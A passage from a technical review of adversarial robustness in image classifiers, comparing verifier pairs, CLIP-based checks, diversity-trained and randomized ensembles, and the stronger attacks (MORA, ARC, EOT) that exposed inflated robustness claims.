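| Robust ResNet-18 in *New Paradigm* | 82.9% | untargeted, 10 steps | 38% |
| The same network | 82.9% | random target, 10 steps | 12% |
| Best network on RobustBench | 93.7% | untargeted, AutoAttack | 21% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the pair than against the single ResNet-18s, even though the pair's attacker had the harder task. The gap is widest when both attacks are targeted, with 56% succeeding against the pair and 12% against a single model. The attack on the pair used 80 steps rather than 10, but that probably explains little of the gap. For a wider network in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, going from 10 untargeted steps to 100 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

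The verifier's threshold is a more likely explanation. On the 2,000 clean images in the CIFAR-10 test, the classifier was right 93.43% of the time and the verifier 85.70%, so their top labels must have differed on at least 7.7% of the images. The system rejected only 5.55%, so on at least 2.2% of the images it accepted the classifier's label even though the verifier ranked another label first. For some classes, the system must therefore accept labels to which the verifier gives a probability below 50%.

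An attacker who targets one of those classes doesn't have to make the wrong label the verifier's top choice, which they would have to do against a single robust classifier. A fairly strong second place may be enough. Requiring both models to have the same top label might well stop more attacks, because the wrong label would again have to come first, but this pair would then reject at least 7.7% of clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test this rule.

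The pair classifies at least 88% of ordinary images correctly, slightly more than a robust classifier of the same size, and the owner of an existing classifier can keep it. But other systems now combine high clean accuracy with more robustness. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of a normally trained and an adversarially trained network instead of using one to check the other. It classifies 95.19% of clean images correctly, and 69.71% under an adaptive attack, without rejecting any. Its networks are much larger than a ResNet-18, so some of the difference is due to size.

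### How much can rejection add?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting attacked images is only a factor of two easier, in attack budget, than labeling them correctly. For example, a system that either rejects or correctly labels every attacked input within a budget of 8/255 can be used to build a classifier that withstands attacks of 4/255.

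When the system rejects an input, the new classifier searches within 4/255 of it for any input that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that input. Such an input always exists, because the original clean image is within 4/255 and the system accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most 8/255 from the original image, so the system's label for it is correct. The search is far too slow for real use, but no one knows how to turn unlimited computing time into robustness, so the result can still be used to test whether a claim about a detector is plausible.

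Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's pair passes easily. The classifier is right on 93% of clean images, and about 44% of attacks on those images fail, so the system handles at most about 41% of images safely at 8/255. The ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* already gets 63.90% right at 4/255 under AutoAttack. The pair's result is credible but well below what rejection could achieve in theory.

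That theoretical gain comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Tramèr's reverse construction turns a classifier into a detector by rejecting any input if a perturbation of at most 4/255 can change its predicted label. A detector built this way from this ResNet-18 would answer correctly on only about 64% of clean images.

A robust classifier can use its own confidence to reject inputs, without a second model. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) tested this on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with a threshold that kept 95% of its correct answers. Under an untargeted attack at 8/255, 57.3% of the accepted predictions were correct. An attack designed around the rejection rule lowered this to 52.2%. Rejection on confidence seems to add little when the attack accounts for it, even if the classifier is robust.

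### When the second model is CLIP

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier shares its architecture and starting weights with the classifier. A very different second model might be harder to fool with the same input. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* with a system called Multi-Shield. Its second model, CLIP, compares the image with a short description of each class, such as "Picture of a dog". Multi-Shield accepts the classifier's label only if CLIP also ranks it first. CLIP has had no adversarial training, and attacks on CLIP alone reduce its accuracy to 0%.

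Villani and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 against the classifier without a check, the classifier with Multi-Shield deciding afterward, and both models together. In the table below, a rejected attack counts as a success for the defense, and the figures for robust classifiers are averages.

| Classifier | No check | Attacker ignores CLIP | Attacker targets both | Clean accuracy lost |
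|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 91.8% | 20.4% | 2.1 points |
| Five robust, CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 91.6% | 62.7% | 1.8 points |
| Four robust, ImageNet | 21.6% | 88.5% | 27.3% | 7.7 points |

If the attacker doesn't know about CLIP, Multi-Shield raises the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy under attack by 32 points. When the attacker targets both models, the gain falls to 3.3 points. The ImageNet classifiers gain 5.7 points, but each of the four loses at least as much clean accuracy as it gains under attack. Rejecting a clean image does less harm than accepting a wrong label, so this tradeoff can still make sense for someone who expects many attacks, but it would be a poor one for most services.

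Under the joint attack, disagreement from CLIP led Multi-Shield to reject only 0.4% to 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. Nearly all of the small gain came from images that the system still labeled correctly, because the attack found no wrong label that both models would give.

When the classifier is undefended, an attacker can reduce either model alone to 0% accuracy, yet the joint attack failed on 20.4% of images, even though any wrong label would do. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's test, a near-copy of the classifier without adversarial training stopped only 0.2% of attacks. A model with different training and architecture therefore seems to offer some protection of its own.

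Villani and colleagues report even larger effects on four other datasets, where they paired CLIP with undefended classifiers. Accuracy under the joint attack, again counting rejections, ranged from 17.2% to 74.4%, though I would not rely on the higher numbers.

 

These classifiers usually take images with about 150,000 color values, roughly fifty times as many as CIFAR-10 images have, so the attacker has many more values to change. The joint attack should succeed more often on such images, so its failures may be due to a weak attack rather than a strong defense.

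On all four datasets, the check helped least when the classifier was a vision transformer. The CLIP models that Villani and colleagues describe are also built on vision transformers. On STL-10, the system withstood 17.2% of joint attacks with a transformer as the classifier, compared with 51.5% and 61.2% for two convolutional networks. Two models of the same type may share more weaknesses, which would make it easier to fool both with one image.

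## How much protection do ensembles trained to fail differently give?

Adding more models barely helps if they all had ordinary training. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) averaged the predictions of several ResNet-20s, which are small image networks. An ensemble of three classified 93.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 1.1% under white-box PGD, and an ensemble of eight classified 2.8% correctly under the same attack. The attacker could change each color value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit of 8/255 (roughly 0.03).

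Networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so an input that fools one often fools the others. Several training methods therefore aim to make ensemble members fail on different inputs. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the members' outputs.

### Averaging, voting and unanimity

Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a dog, and three members now give these probabilities:

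| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Member B | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Member C | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.63 |

If the system averages the probabilities, it answers "cat", even though two of the three members are right. The attacker only had to make one member very confident in "cat" and the other two less confident in "dog". If the system takes a majority vote, it still answers "dog", and the attacker has to make a second member answer "cat". If the system requires unanimity, it rejects the picture, and the attacker has to make all three members answer "cat".

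Some systems average the raw class scores instead of the probabilities. Raw scores have no upper limit, so one member with an extreme score can shift the average even more.

Requiring all members to agree makes it hardest for an attacker to get a wrong label accepted, but it also rejects more clean inputs. If eight members each mislabeled 5% of clean images, and their mistakes were independent, all eight would be right on only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of the images. The system would reject most of the rest. Real members share many of their mistakes, so they would reject fewer images than this. Requiring unanimity also makes it easier for an attacker to block an input, because disrupting one member is enough.

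The ensembles below mostly average their members' outputs or take a vote, and their developers report robust accuracy. Robust accuracy doesn't measure how often an attack would pass a unanimity check, because an input that fools the average may still leave the members in disagreement, as in the table.

### Four ways to make members differ

*Learning from Peers* (2025) divides this research into two aims: making the members' outputs more diverse, and making attacks transfer less between members.

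*Adaptive Diversity Promoting*, or ADP, pursues the first aim. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, let the members agree on the right class but encourage them to spread their remaining probability differently. On a picture of a dog, one member's second choice might be "cat" and another's "horse". The training loss is

L₍ADP₎ = Σᵢ CEᵢ − α · H(p̄) − β · log D

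CEᵢ is the cross-entropy loss of member i, and H(p̄) is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is higher when those probabilities are more spread out. D measures diversity. It is the squared volume spanned by the members' lists of probabilities for the wrong classes, with each list scaled to length one. D is 1 if the lists are all at right angles and 0 if two are identical. Pang and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 0.5 in their main tests.

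GAL, the *gradient alignment loss*, works on the gradients instead. Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced it in 2019. It adds a penalty that grows with the cosine similarity between two members' gradients with respect to the input,

cos(∇ₓLᵢ, ∇ₓLⱼ)

which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. If brightening a pixel raises one member's loss and lowers another's, an attacker can't use that pixel against both.

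*PARL* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to the hidden layers. For each pair of members, its *pairwise adversarially robust loss* uses cosine similarity to compare how the outputs of corresponding layers change with the input. It sums the similarities over the chosen layers, averages them over the training images, and adds the result to the classification loss with a weight of 0.5. Alam and colleagues applied the penalty to the first seven convolution layers. Using fewer layers raised clean accuracy but let more transferred attacks succeed.

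DVERGE trains each member on inputs that expose another member's weaknesses. Suppose the training batch contains a cat and a dog. The procedure makes small changes to the cat picture until a hidden layer of member A responds to it almost as it does to the dog. To a person, the picture still shows a cat. Member B then has to label it "cat". The roles rotate, so every member learns to resist the patterns that mislead the others. For member i, the loss is

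Σ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ CEᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ)

where x′ⱼ is the picture changed to mislead member j, and yₛ is its original label. This replaces the ordinary classification loss. Unlike adversarial training, it doesn't require a member to resist attacks on itself, so members can keep relying on fragile patterns as long as they rely on different ones.

DVERGE is nearly as slow to train as an adversarially trained ensemble. Yang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s on one graphics card in 1 hour with ordinary training, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 hours with GAL, 10.5 hours with DVERGE and 11.5 hours with adversarial training.

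### Attackers who can't see the weights

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that attacks built on a substitute model should fail if ADP really kept members from sharing weaknesses. Yang and colleagues measured transfer directly by attacking one member at a time with a perturbation budget of 0.03. In ensembles of three, 60% to 70% of successful attacks on one ADP member also fooled another. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members. With DVERGE, only 3% to 6% transferred.

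They then attacked whole ensembles. For the black-box tests, they used substitute ensembles to make 30 attacked versions of each image, varying the algorithm, loss and starting point. An image counted as correct only if the target ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. In one test the attacker trained the substitutes normally, and in the other with the same defense as the target. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of five models, with a perturbation budget of 0.03.

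| Training | Clean images | Black-box, ordinary substitutes | Black-box, same defense | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | – | 0% |
| ADP | 93.2% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 91.1% | 33.3% | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial training | 78.6% | 73.8% | – | 48.5% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 83.4% | 76.6% | – | 42.2% |

DVERGE gives useful protection against an attacker who knows neither the weights nor the defense. About half of that protection disappears when the attacker trains substitute models in the same way, and very little is left against an attacker who knows the weights.

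The black-box results also revealed gradient masking in ADP. At a perturbation budget of 0.02, an eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box PGD but 0.4% under the transferred attacks. The white-box attacker had more information but did worse, so the gradients must have been misleading, as Yang and colleagues also concluded.

PARL's results follow a similar pattern. Alam and colleagues attacked three-member ensembles with transferred PGD at a budget of 0.07, and accuracy was 15.7% for PARL, 9.7% for DVERGE and 1.6% for an ordinary ensemble. PARL's figure would probably be lower in Yang and colleagues' stricter test, which requires an ensemble to withstand 30 versions of each image. A three-member DVERGE ensemble scored only 1.5% in that test at the same budget. Alam and colleagues described PARL's robustness to white-box attacks as "still quite low", which they considered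 unsurprising because the method spreads weaknesses among members without removing them.

Shukla (2025), in *Guardian of the Ensembles*, presents a newer version of the method and reports a 24.8% increase in robust accuracy over the best earlier method at a budget of 0.07.

### An ensemble with a verification layer

MODEF, the defense presented in *Denoising and Verification Cross-Layer Ensemble Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Chow, Wei and colleagues, 2019), comes closest to using an ensemble verifier as a separate check. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adds two layers of protection around it. The first layer has two networks that remove noise from the image. They were trained on images with different kinds of artificial noise, so they produce two different cleaned versions. The second layer is a group of verifiers, which are classifiers trained for the same task, and it receives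 both versions.

The verifiers need to be accurate and make different mistakes. Chow and colleagues collected ten pretrained models and scored possible teams with the kappa coefficient, which measures how often two models agree beyond chance. For CIFAR-10, they used all ten. The system averages the verifiers' probabilities for each cleaned version and returns the label from the version with the more confident average. It can also flag inputs it can't repair.

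On CIFAR-10, MODEF repaired or flagged an average of 94% of attacked images across ten attacks, compared with 61% for an adversarially trained model. MODEF did worst against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, where it repaired or flagged 80%. Its accuracy on clean images was 96.3%.

However, this was an easy test. Chow and colleagues attacked 100 images per dataset. They call the attacks black-box, but the algorithms follow the gradients of the classifier that MODEF protects. The attacker knew nothing about the denoisers and verifiers. Some of the changes were also very small, and one iterative gradient attack changed color values by at most 0.008, or about 2/255. The 94% therefore measures how rarely minimal attacks on one model also fool ten others. The result for Yang's ordinary ensembles gives little reason to expect ten ordinarily trained verifiers to withstand a joint attack.

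### The first white-box results were too high

Pang and colleagues tested ADP against white-box attacks. With five members and a budget of 0.01, they reported 44.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 37.4% for an ordinary ensemble. The ordinary ensemble's score should have been a warning that the attack was too weak, because an ensemble with no defense should fail almost completely. When Yang and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD from five random starting points at the same budget, their ADP ensemble classified 11.2% of images correctly and their ordinary one 1.8%.

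ADP was also one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. They sorted the lessons from their attacks into six themes. ADP illustrates only the theme of optimizing the loss in different ways, which means choosing a suitable algorithm, running it for enough steps and repeating it. ADP had looked robust because earlier attacks had not optimized the loss well enough.

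*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) identifies two reasons why ensembles are harder to attack than single models. When members are trained to have different gradients, those gradients can point in opposite directions, which makes the combined gradient small or uninformative. Averaging probabilities can also mask the gradients of very confident members.

Their attack, MORA, is a version of PGD that recalculates at each step how much effort to spend on each member. A member gets more weight if fooling it would change the ensemble's answer more. When the ensemble averages probabilities, a member that is still right gets a weight proportional to

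w = s₍wrong₎ · (1 + s₍true₎ − s₍wrong₎)

where s₍true₎ is the member's probability for the true class and s₍wrong₎ its probability for the strongest wrong class. A member that is already wrong gets no weight, so it no longer interferes with the attack on the others.

For example, a member that gives the true class 0.5 and a wrong class 0.4 gets a weight of 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44. A member that gives those classes 0.99 and 0.005 gets about 0.01. MORA concentrates on the less confident member, where the same effort achieves much more. It mixes the reweighted scores with the ensemble's own output and rescales both so that high confidence doesn't flatten the gradient.

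In a majority vote, the vote count stays constant until a member changes its answer, so it has no useful gradient. MORA also replaces this count with a steep but smooth approximation.

Yu, Gao and Xu ran the attack on ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, which makes the members' gradients differ and also smooths each member's loss. Each ensemble averages its members' probabilities, and the attack budget is 0.01. "Earlier figure" is the accuracy that the developers reported or that Yu, Gao and Xu reproduced with the developers' code.

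| Defense | Members | Clean images | Earlier figure | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS | 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
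| TRS | 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the eight-member GAL ensemble by ten points, even though AutoAttack used 4,900 iterations and MORA used at most 1,400. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for an ensemble than for a single classifier.

The eight-member DVERGE ensemble lost only four points from its earlier figure, so its robustness at this small budget seems to be real. That robustness doesn't extend much further, though, since plain PGD reduced the accuracy of Yang's eight-member DVERGE ensemble to 26.3% at a budget of 0.02 and 10.7% at 0.03.

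### Fooling a minority can be enough

MORA often made an ensemble's averaged prediction wrong while most of the members were still right, as in the dog example. With eight members, three wrong ones could be enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged raw scores.

Majority voting was the least robust rule for most of the ensembles, even though the attacker has to fool at least half of the members. Under the MORA attack, the eight-member DVERGE ensemble had 60.5% accuracy when it averaged raw scores, 55.6% when it averaged probabilities and 46.1% when it voted. The figures for GAL were 30.7%, 27.4% and 20.2%, respectively.

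This is probably because a vote ignores confidence. Five members that are barely wrong outvote three that are confidently right, even when averaging their outputs might still give the right answer. The attacker has to fool more members, but only by a small margin each.

Voting also produced some of the most misleading test results. A three-member ADP ensemble that used voting appeared to have 41.6% accuracy under attack, but the MORA attack reduced it to 0.3%.

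### How many members does the attacker know?

An attacker may have the weights of some of an ensemble's models but not others. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, examined such cases with an ensemble of four ResNet-50s. SHIELD trains each model on images with a different level of JPEG compression, compresses incoming images at random levels, and takes a majority vote. The attacker ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255, targeting the label to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability.

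SHIELD was right on 63.3% of the ImageNet pictures when no one attacked them. Its accuracy fell as the attacker learned more:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Architecture only | 38.1% |
| Architecture and defense, with four substitute models | 21.4% |
| Defense and one member's weights | 20.3% |
| Everything | 1.7% |

An attacker with one member's weights could therefore do most of the damage. Attacks built on four well-chosen substitute models did nearly as much, so keeping the weights secret would not have protected SHIELD.

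Getting a specific wrong label was much harder. An attacker with none of the members' weights never succeeded, while one with all four members' weights succeeded in 64.3% of attempts. This matters for a unanimity rule, which an attacker can pass only by getting every member to give the same wrong answer.

Cornelius and colleagues also tested whether more independent members would help. SHIELD's four members had all been trained from the same starting network, and their weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.64. When Cornelius and colleagues trained each member from scratch, the similarity fell to 0.42, and an attacker with full knowledge made the ensemble output the attacker's chosen label in 48.9% of attempts instead of 64.3%. But causing some wrong answer was still almost as easy, and accuracy under that attack was only 2.2%.

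### Members with adversarial training

Ensembles resist attacks much better when each member is robust by itself. In the five-member comparison above, adversarial training left 48.5% accuracy under white-box PGD, more than nine times as much as DVERGE, but clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

It is less clear how much of this comes from having several members. According to Alam and colleagues, Grefenstette and colleagues found in 2018 that adversarially training two models as one ensemble gave more robustness than training a single model that way, or than training two separately and combining them. Beyond a few members, however, the gain seems small. Yang's adversarially trained ensembles had 48.2% accuracy under attack with three members, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. Going from three to eight also raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 79.4%, but required about 2.7 times as much computation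 for each prediction.

Adding a diversity method to adversarial training can reduce robustness. Tramèr and colleagues had noticed that many defenses combined with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. At a budget of 0.03, five-member ensembles had 42.2% accuracy with DVERGE and adversarial training combined, compared with 48.5% with adversarial training alone. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks have limited capacity, so the capacity they use to learn different fragile patterns is not available for robust ones.

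The combination of DVERGE and adversarial training also became less robust as the ensemble grew. Under MORA with a budget of 0.03, Yu, Gao and Xu measured 42.7% accuracy with three members, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%. The training loss probably caused this decline, though they took it as a sign that larger ensembles can harm robustness. DVERGE's term sums over all the other members, so it grows with the ensemble and outweighs the adversarial training. Ensembles that used only adversarial training did not decline in this way.

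Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, tried to coordinate the members better. Their method, iGAT, runs PGD against a whole trained ensemble and assigns each attacked image to one member for further training. With eight members, the one that gives the true class the highest probability has about a 50% chance of getting the image, the next one 25%, and so on. Members therefore specialize in the difficult cases they already handle best. When the ensemble gets an image wrong, a second term in the loss penalizes the highest probability that any member gives to any class, which discourages confident mistakes.

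The table shows how iGAT affects the CIFAR-10 accuracy of four kinds of ensemble, each with eight ResNet-20s, under AutoAttack with the full budget of 8/255. SoE uses its most confident member's prediction, and CLDL diversifies both predictions and gradients.

| Ensemble | Before iGAT | After iGAT |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 40.4% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 39.5% |
| CLDL | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| SoE | 32.7% | 34.5% |

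These versions of ADP and DVERGE must have had adversarial training, since the plain ones have almost no robustness at this budget. iGAT helped ADP considerably and the others only a little. Deng and Mu's headline figure of "up to 17%" is the relative increase in ADP's accuracy under PGD, from 39.6% to 46.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, iGAT lowered CLDL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 15.5% to 14.4%.

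AutoAttack is probably a fair test here, because it came within 0.1 points of MORA on adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles that average probabilities. Masking therefore seems to matter much less when the members are robust.

Accuracy under attack still depends heavily on how the ensemble combines its members' outputs. An eight-member GAL ensemble had 36.8% accuracy under AutoAttack when it averaged its members' probabilities, but only 9.3% when it scored each class by the highest probability any member gave it. Under the second rule, one overconfident member can determine the ensemble's prediction.

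### Why two members might beat one

Deng and Mu also proved that, under certain conditions, two networks together make fewer mistakes than one. The proof concerns *ambiguous pairs*, which are pairs of examples that lie very close together but have different labels. Adversarial training makes a network respond less sharply to small changes in its input, so a network that labels one example in a pair correctly is likely to mislabel the other by giving it the same label.

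The proof assumes a network is fairly confident when it is right and less confident when wrong. The network must give a correct label a probability of at least 0.5 + 1/J, where J is a constant greater than 2, and give the mistaken label on the neighbor at most that much. The proof requires this pattern to occur with a probability of at least 42.5%.

With J = 5, the dividing line is 0.7. Suppose one network gives the right class a probability of 0.75 and the wrong one 0.25, while the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The average for the right class is 0.575, so the two networks together classify the input correctly. A system that used only one network would be wrong if it had the second. Deng and Mu show that the expected error on ambiguous pairs is therefore lower for the two networks together, whether their probabilities are averaged or the maximum is taken.

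The theorem is much narrower than the experiments it accompanies. It covers two simple, fully connected networks whose loss doesn't curve too sharply, while the experiments use eight convolutional networks. It also applies only to a fixed set of examples. The proof assumes that a network is rarely confidently wrong, but an attacker searching for new inputs will look for those cases, so the theorem doesn't give a certificate of robustness.

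The theorem also does not show that an ensemble is a good use of computation, because it compares two networks with one network of the same kind, which is half their total size. Deng and Mu's experiments compare ensembles with one another, not with a single larger network.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Two is Better than One* (2025) describes a method that creates several members by removing different weights from one trained network, then selects the smallest group with a high "Robust Diversity" score. The score is near 1 if the other members are likely to resist an attack that defeats one of them, and 0 if they fail together. The score depends on which attacks the developers used to calculate it, so an attacker who optimizes against the whole ensemble may still find inputs on which the members fail together.

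In a rough comparison, a single network did better under attack than an ensemble. Deng and Mu's best ensemble, ADP with iGAT, classified 85.0% of clean images correctly and 40.4% under AutoAttack. The robust ResNet-18 on RobustBench classified 85.7% and 52.5% correctly. It needs about 1.7 times as much computation as the ensemble's eight ResNet-20s, and its developers trained it differently, so the twelve-point gap under attack can't be due entirely to using one network instead of eight. A fair test would give a single network the same training method and total computation as the ensemble.

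## Do random and multi-resolution ensembles resist attack, or only hide their gradients?

An ensemble of eight networks normally takes eight times as much computation to run as one. A *randomized ensemble* runs only one member for each query, drawing member i with probability αᵢ regardless of the input. An attacker may know all the weights and probabilities but can't know which member will be drawn. Robust accuracy is then an average over the draw, so an attacked image that only one of three equally likely members misclassifies counts as two-thirds correct.

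That average applies only when the attacker gets one try. If the system draws a member at random each time and the attacker can resubmit the same image, an image that fools one member in three has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − (2/3)³).

Pinot and colleagues built a randomized ensemble of two networks in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). They trained the first network adversarially and the second on images altered to fool the first. The system used the first network about 90% of the time. They tested the ensemble by running PGD on an average of the two networks' raw class scores, weighted by each network's probability of being used. The pair seemed about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

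### Why PGD on the average loss can miss

An attacker can also run PGD on the average of a randomized ensemble's member losses, weighted by the members' probabilities. Suppose an ensemble has two equally likely linear classifiers with scores of 0.9 − a and 0.9 − b, and each is right when its score is positive. The input starts at a = b = 0, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1. Spending the whole budget on a fools the first classifier, so the ensemble is wrong half the time. But PGD on the average loss raises a and b equally and ends at a = b = 0.71, where it fools neither classifier. Averaging the scores first, as Pinot and colleagues did, leads to the same point.

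PGD did increase the average cross-entropy loss, which is 0.60 at that point and only 0.54 at a = 1, b = 0. But a higher average loss doesn't always mean more mistakes.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested pairs like Pinot's with PGD on the average loss. They proved that for linear classifiers, each step of this attack is the same as a step against an "auxiliary classifier" whose weights mix those of the members. That classifier may not be in the ensemble, so PGD can miss a harmful input. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) had already reported that attacking the average can be arbitrarily ineffective, and showed that finding the best attack is NP-hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the number of input values.

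Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each member, it finds the nearest decision boundary and adds a change large enough to cross it, then scales the total change to fit the budget. It keeps the new total only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, ARC is guaranteed to find a harmful input if one exists and all members were right at the start. For deep networks, it repeats the procedure in small steps and treats each network as linear near the current input, but the guarantee no longer applies.

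The table gives robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Network | First member alone, PGD | Random pair, PGD on average loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

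Under ARC, every pair did worse than its first member alone. The defender's best strategy was to use the first member every time rather than randomize.

Another warning sign was that the ResNet-20 pair's apparent accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.0% when Dbouk and Shanbhag added ten random restarts to PGD on the average loss. Extra restarts should never raise accuracy, but PGD kept the attempt with the highest average loss, which often wasn't the one that lowered accuracy most.

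Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested an ensemble that picks at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, the method that gives members different weaknesses. At 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. Each network resisted about 87% of the attacks built on another, but on average about 2.6 of the three networks misclassified each ARC image. A single input can therefore fool most members even when attacks transfer poorly between them.

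### When a random choice helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when choosing randomly between two classifiers is more robust than using the better one alone. For some inputs, an attacker can fool either classifier, but no single perturbation fools both. Randomizing helps only if the share of such inputs is larger than the difference between the two classifiers' error rates under attack. When it does help, it is always best to choose each classifier with equal probability.

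This explains why Pinot's pairs failed. An attacker can always fool the second network, so the pair's error rate can't fall below 50% unless the first network's error rate is already below 50%. The ResNet-18 in the table misclassified about 48% of attacked images by itself, so a second network with no robustness could not improve on it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained ensembles in which every member has some robustness, by training each new network on adversarial examples made against the whole random ensemble. Four ResNet-18s trained this way had 52.1% accuracy under the ARC attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.7% for a single ResNet-18, and each prediction took no more compute. Four networks with ordinary adversarial training and different random starting weights reached 51.4%. Randomizing therefore helps slightly, and most of the benefit comes from having several robust networks.

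### An ensemble inside one network

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) makes an ensemble from the layers of a single network. For each 32 × 32 image, the system makes copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, scales them back up and stacks them, so the network receives 12 color channels instead of three. It also adds random noise to the copies, shifts them by up to three pixels and slightly changes their contrast and color.

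The system then reads a prediction from each inner layer with a small linear classifier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car, most of the earlier layers still respond as they would to a dog.

To combine the layers' predictions, they invented a rule called CrossMax, which stops one overconfident layer from deciding the answer. Suppose three layers give these raw scores:

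| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 |

The average score is 3 for "dog" and 8.7 for "cat", so averaging would give "cat" because of layer C alone. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score from all of that layer's scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest new score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are 0. It then takes the middle score for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and answers "dog". When CrossMax combines many layers of one network, it uses the third-highest score instead of the middle one.

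The best version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Under the version of AutoAttack for models with random components, with a budget of 8/255, it had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The first figure was close to the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, though it came from only 128 images, and the second was five points above the best CIFAR-100 result there. Attacks on the network also produced changes that looked like the target class to a person. This often happens with robust networks, so it seemed to support the result.

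### What hid the attack

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with its official code. Under the original evaluation, accuracy was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. To test whether the attack used in that evaluation worked properly, they replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every image had a misclassified neighbor within the attacker's reach. A good attack should find such a neighbor for every image, but the original attack found one for only 60% of them.

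They also plotted how the loss changes around an image. The surface was full of sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random changes fixed. Gradient steps could still get stuck after that because of CrossMax. Its output depends on only a few of the layers' scores at a time, and a small change to the image can switch it to different ones. This probably makes the gradient unreliable beyond a small step.

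Zhang and colleagues corrected both problems with standard techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and ran the resulting images through the real defense. To handle the randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws at each step, which is called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). The table shows accuracy on 100 images as they added each correction.

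| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
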